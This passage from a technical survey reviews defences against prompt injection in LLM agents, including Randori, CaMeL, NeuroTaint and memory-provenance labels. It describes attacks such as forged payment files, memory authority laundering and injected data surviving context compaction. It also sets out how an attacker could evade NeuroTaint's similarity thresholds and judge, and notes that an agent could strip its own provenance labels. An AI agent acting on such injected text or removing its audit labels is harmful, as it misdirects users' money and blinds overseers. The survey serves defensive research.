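|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | allowed | 36 | 281 | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | allowed | 36 | 274 | 0 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | allowed | 31 | 257 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | removed | 30 | 260 | 0 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | removed | 26 | 243 | 0 |

With endorsement, two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs. Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks, and far more than CaMeL with them. The confidence intervals are wide, about ±20 percentage points for the runs without attacks.

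Garby and colleagues describe this as near-perfect security with almost no loss of usefulness. But the comparison with CaMeL favours Randori because Randori's policies are looser. To schedule a payment, for example, Randori requires a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient. The looser policies may explain why MiMo completed 26 tasks with Randori even without endorsement, and only 18 with CaMeL.

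Endorsement also moves a security decision from the policy to the planner. The planner decides before it reads any untrusted data, so an outsider can't manipulate it into endorsing something. But nothing prevents the planner from endorsing everything. The `bounded_endorse` wrapper wouldn't help with the bill, because an account number can't come from a short fixed list.

### Attacks that the plan defeats without any labels

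Garby and colleagues count 97 of the banking suite's 144 combinations of task and attack in which a plan fixed in advance is normally enough to stop the attack. For instance, if the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, the plan contains no payment for an attacker to redirect. In the other 47, the plan already contains what the attacker needs, so only a check on the data can guarantee protection.

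An overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well the checks work. A system that fixed its plan in advance and failed all 47 of the harder cases would still resist 67 per cent of attacks. Garby and colleagues apply this point to the near-perfect scores of TACIT and of Zhou and colleagues' TypeGuard, arguing that every attack on these systems belongs with the harder cases because both let the model write code after it has seen untrusted data.

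This would make the two scores more impressive, but the argument applies better to TypeGuard than to TACIT, whose AgentDojo tools sealed outsiders' text so that the main model never read it. The argument also doesn't account for the model's own resistance to attacks. TypeGuard's successor, ELBA, resisted the same kinds of attack even with its policies switched off.

The model's resistance also makes Randori's score harder to interpret. In the 47 harder combinations, Randori resisted 421 of 423 attacks. CaMeL without policy checks resisted 279 of 282, with only the models' own resistance to stop the attacks. AgentDojo's standard attacks are too weak to show how much protection Randori's labels add, so the theorem is better evidence for the labels than the benchmark is.

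### A file that the user asks the agent to obey

Both successful attacks on Randori used the same combination of task and injection. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planner had to endorse the details from the file to complete the task, so the money went to the attacker.

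Randori's labels were correct throughout. A label records that the account number came from the file, which is true whether the file is genuine or forged, so a policy based only on labels must treat the two files alike. Randori pays both with endorsement and neither without it. Paying only the genuine one would require judging what the text means, and an attacker can write text to mislead that judgment.

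The same case was one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation, and the researchers placed it outside their threat model. Secrecy has a similar limit. *DelegateGuard* (2026) tested a permission check for agents that delegate work to one another. The check let three leaks through, all in a workflow whose proper output was a review comment on a public code repository. Label-based flow control also let three through. A monitor that searched outgoing text for a planted secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate messages.

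AgentDojo may make such cases look rarer than they are. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted only 6 tasks among AgentDojo's 97 that require an agent to change its plan after reading something. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this, each with at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. Planning-based defences, including CaMeL, lost much of their usefulness on it. They did not test Randori, but its plan is also fixed before it reads any real data.

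These requests are also the most vulnerable to attack. Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks by how much the request specifies. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user left the choice of action to the content than when the user named the action, whether or not the agent had to look up the details. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) adds that people usually delegate in casual, ambiguous language, which agents tend to interpret broadly. An endorsement is legitimate only if the user meant to trust the file, and a vague request may not show whether they did.

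PerMIT asks the user to decide, on an approval screen that shows the exact value, the user's original request and the source. This would let the user catch an account number they know is wrong. But if the user has never paid this company before and the forged file is the only copy of the bill, the screen shows a plausible number from the expected file, and the user may not notice the forgery.

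## NeuroTaint: reconstructing flows from an agent's logs

When an agent has paid a forged bill, someone has to work out which text led to the payment. CaMeL and LLMbda track this while the agent runs, but most agents leave only a log of prompts, tool calls and results. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced NeuroTaint, which audits such a log and tries to connect each risky action with the outside text behind it. The audit runs after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent the payment.

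### Three ways for text to reach an action

A model call contains no variables to track, and searching for copied text fails once the model rewords its source. For example, a web page may tell the agent to forward all mail to an archive address, and the agent may write that it is copying in the archiving service as good practice, which shares few words with the original instruction. Static analysers such as TaintP2X have to predict what a model will do with its input, whereas NeuroTaint can compare the actual input and output.

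Cai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of flow:

- **Content carried over.** A research agent reads a page with a hidden instruction to include a confidential patient note in its report, in polished language. The report describes the patient's treatment in new words.
- **Influence on a decision.** A search result states that all results must first go to an outside address, and the agent sends them there instead of running its usual code.
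- **Reuse after storage.** An agent saves a confidential revenue forecast, and three days later it puts the figures in a report.

The second example also involves carried-over content, because the agent copied the outside address in its call from the search result. A clearer case would be a customer's email that persuades the support assistant to refund an order the clerk had named, since the call would contain none of the customer's words.

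### From the log to a finding

NeuroTaint builds a graph with a node for each tool call. The edges carry taint labels that record the source's identity, the time and a confidence between 0 and 1. When the agent calls a sink such as `send_email`, NeuroTaint collects every source with a path to that call and compares each source's text with the call's arguments.

| Test | Evidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
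| Marker | a random identifier that NeuroTaint added to the source | exact match |
| Shared string | text in common, as a share of the shorter text | 0.15 |
| Meaning | similarity of the two texts' embeddings | 0.60, or 0.85 for text from memory |
| Fragments | the same comparison for a few sentences at a time | 0.60, with coverage of 0.10 |

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them:

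similarity = e(source) · e(argument) / (‖e(source)‖ ‖e(argument)‖).

The last test is needed because one planted sentence barely changes the embedding of a long page. The string test accepts weak evidence. For a 60-character argument, nine shared characters are enough.

If all four tests fail, NeuroTaint uses a counterfactual test. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as a message that the search found nothing, and has a judge model predict, without rerunning the agent, whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision, along with the judge's confidence.

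### What a counterfactual can establish

A single rerun would not settle the question either. Suppose the support assistant issues a certain refund in half of all runs, whether or not it has read the customer's email. The logged run issued it. One rerun without the email has an even chance of not issuing it, and an investigator would then wrongly blame the email. The quantity of interest is a difference between probabilities,

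effect = P(refund | email) − P(refund | neutral text),

and estimating it takes many runs of each kind.

The tool described in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this by changing one step, letting the agent continue from there many times, and reporting the shift in outcomes with a confidence interval. It can also redraw the model's choice at a step without changing anything else, which shows how much the outcome depends on chance at that point. The tool found the planted causes in small synthetic examples, but Shah used simulated tools because real actions such as payments can't safely be repeated many times. Shah also cites a benchmark on which the best methods correctly identified the step that caused a failure only about 14 per cent of the time. NeuroTaint's yes-or-no question is easier, but the figure is a reason for caution about verdicts that nobody has tested by rerunning the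 agent.

Reruns also have to start from the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot with the same random seed always agreed with one another, but they didn't always match the original run. They differed from it in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

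Cai and colleagues handle variation by running each test scenario five times and taking a majority vote, but an investigator has only one log of the incident.

Removing sources one at a time can also miss sources that influenced the agent. If two emails each contain enough to trigger the refund, the agent would still issue it after one was removed, so the test identifies neither as a cause.

Even a well-measured effect does not show that anything went wrong. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of agent traces that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence that attributes a proposed tool call to its causes, therefore checks for influence beyond what the user's request warrants. This is a better test, but it doesn't help with a forged file like the one that defeated Randori, because the user had asked the agent to follow that file.

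### TaintBench

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, to test NeuroTaint. Outside text is supposed to reach or influence a sink in only half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, compared with 0.505 and 0.540 for FIDES. The two systems were nearly tied on two existing benchmarks of unsafe agent behaviour.

| Benchmark | FIDES, F1 | NeuroTaint, F1 |
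|---|---|---|
| TaintBench | 0.522 | 0.928 |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attacks | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| ToolEmu, 79 cases resembling injections | 0.760 | 0.760 |

The large gap therefore appears only on the benchmark that NeuroTaint's developers built. They had reason to build their own, since InjecAgent and ToolEmu label unsafe actions but do not record where the text came from.

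Instead of switching off each test in turn, the researchers grouped the 200 real flows by the evidence needed to find them:

| Evidence needed | Flows | NeuroTaint found | FIDES found |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| shared string | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| meaning, across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| meaning, other cases | 55 | 47 | 35 |
| fragments | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| counterfactual | 40 | 37 | 17 |

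FIDES is a poor baseline for this task because it is designed to block actions, not to attribute them to a particular text. It raised an alarm in 94 of 140 ordinary control scenarios because a source and a sink both occurred, which is what a cautious blocker should do. Its misses are harder to explain. A conservative label tracker should rarely miss text copied word for word, yet FIDES missed 6 of the 15 marker cases. It also flagged none of the 80 scenarios in four of the frameworks, which suggests a problem with how the researchers connected it. Leaving those four out raises its F1 to 0.578, still below the 0.667 that a detector would score by flagging all 400 scenarios.

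NeuroTaint's own score also needs qualification, because NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 control scenarios whose output shares a subject with the source but isn't derived from it. These are the controls that test whether a tool can distinguish similar text from derived text. They make up only 7 per cent of TaintBench's controls, but a research agent that reads ten pages on one subject and writes about it would produce such cases constantly.

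Cai and colleagues also used a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies", a term they don't explain. If it refers to the benchmark's control scenarios, the detector's settings depended on the right answer, and the precision of 0.921 is too high.

The labels describe what each scenario was meant to do, which isn't always what happened. NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 when the agent was Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4.1 mini, probably in large part because the stronger model often refused to act on the injected text, so many of the flows counted as missed may never have occurred.

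NeuroTaint is more convincing as a way to choose what to review. It flagged 203 scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged which of them involved an unsafe action. Claude dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows. The audit takes only about a quarter of a second for each unit of execution.

None of this is a guarantee against an attacker who knows the thresholds. The embedding model is public, so an attacker can try different wordings until the agent's likely paraphrase scores below 0.60. The judge would still examine the call, but its prompt includes the agent's original history, so the attacker can also write text aimed at the judge. Cai and colleagues exclude look-alike characters and images from their threat model.

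### Path 3 across two sessions

Suppose that on Path 3, the stored summary of the stranger's web page states that a customer is owed a refund, and the assistant issues the refund in the next session. Whether an auditor can trace the refund to the page depends on what the program saved with the summary.

| Event | Label stored with the summary | Summary stored alone |
|---|---|---|
| the assistant fetches the page | the page is a source | the page is a source |
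| `memory.save` stores the summary | the page's label goes with it | the label stays in the first session |
| the next session loads the summary | NeuroTaint restores the label | the text looks like the company's own note |
| the assistant calls `issue_refund` | NeuroTaint can test the page as a cause | there is no outside source to test |

NeuroTaint stores the label in the memory entry's metadata and saves its graph between sessions. The support assistant would need extra code for this, because NeuroTaint monitors tool calls but `start_session` loads the summary with an ordinary function.

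Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, observe that FIDES erases its labels when a planning run ends, which would explain why FIDES found only 5 of the 30 flows across sessions or agents. Costa and colleagues' formal rules label stored data, but a database keeps the label only if someone has built a place to store it. Ouyang and Hou also note that NeuroTaint does not protect its labels cryptographically. An agent that can edit its own memory files might therefore remove the labels.

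A stored label also needs a rule for what happens when a model combines or rewrites entries. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, propose that a claim in memory may have no more authority than its least trusted source:

authority(claim) ≤ min { authority(s) : s supports the claim }.

This is Denning's join, applied to each claim instead of the whole conversation. The platform records the source, so the words "user-confirmed" in a summary don't give it more authority. Only a recorded confirmation from the user, tied to a particular action and target, can raise the summary's authority. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) extends the principle to decisions. If an outsider's text led the model to choose a tool, the choice counts as the outsider's, even though the tool's name came from the developer's list.

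### When a model writes the memory

Without such a rule, models regularly attribute a stranger's claim to the user. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a web page contains an instruction to resume a numbered workflow when setting up monitors, and the agent saves this as the user's own workflow. When the researchers asked models to write useful memories without tracking sources, the models made this kind of change in 95.8 to 100 per cent of attacks adapted from AgentDojo.

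*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the loss matters. It uses 350 pairs of conversations in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source that could not authorise its later use. In 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, some memories gave claims from the second source too much authority. On average, this happened to 17.8 per cent of those claims. The systems left another 74 per cent out of memory, which is mostly how they avoided the error.

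The researchers then gave models a stored claim and a task that depended on it:

| What the model received | Unauthorised actions taken | Authorised actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| the bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| the claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| the bare claim with an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| the described source and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the bare claim, the models acted about equally often whether or not they had permission, because the text no longer showed whether they had it. In a full pipeline, where a model also assigned the labels, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9 per cent to none, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. But these tests relied on the model to follow the label, and GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1 per cent of the unauthorised actions when it received the bare claim with a correct label. A fixed check in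 the program, such as the one Xu and colleagues use, doesn't depend on the model following the label.

Memory can also create false permissions without an attack. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who may order only lunches from a caterer. A later accounting record lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", the model updates its notes to match, and the agent then approves a $6,000 order for refreshments. When models updated structured notes a little at a time, they created false permissions for up to 45.4 per cent of unauthorised requests, and the agents acted on 99 per cent of these. A correct source label would not catch every such error, because a note can cite the right approver and still misstate the limits of the permission.

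The main problem was updating notes from older notes. Agents took 27.7 per cent of unauthorised actions when their notes were built up this way, but 0.8 per cent when the model wrote the notes in one go from the full history. Rebuilding the notes at regular intervals reduced the figure from 27.7 to 4.3 per cent. However, a history eventually grows too long to fit in a prompt, which is why agents summarise it.

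### Compaction within a session

*Compaction* replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary when the model's context is nearly full. Fei, Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex for *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026). Every time, the program inserted the summary as a user message. A stranger's text that had arrived as a tool result, which has no authority, could therefore return in the user's role.

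This matters most for defences that derive an agent's permissions from the user's request. Fei and colleagues tested one called Progent, configured to write a new policy for each request. In one experiment, the user gives their landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, from an attacker, states a different account number as plain data. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, it allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.5. Neither model wrote a policy that allowed the payment when it worked from the user's own messages.

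Better summaries would only partly help. Recent models marked injected *instructions* as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept them, but they seldom marked an account number presented as data. Fei and colleagues prove that this has no general remedy in the text itself. Let p_L be the probability that a system accepts a value from a legitimate record and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forgery. If the system sees only text, then

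p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where TV is the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how distinguishable genuine and forged texts are. If the attacker copies the format and style of real notices perfectly, the distance is 0 and the system must accept both equally often.

In their fix, the program signs each user message when it arrives and carries it through compaction unchanged. The policy generator receives exactly those messages, or nothing if a check fails, while the agent still reads the summary. An attacker can then block an action but can't influence the policy. In 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, no attack succeeded while the agent read the summary. The agent completed 19 of the 40 tasks when the summary arrived as a tool result, compared with 27 without compaction.

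The signatures protect only what the user has said. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the landlord's notice gives, the agent has to rely on the notice. The limit on text-only systems then applies again, unless the program can authenticate the notice's sender.
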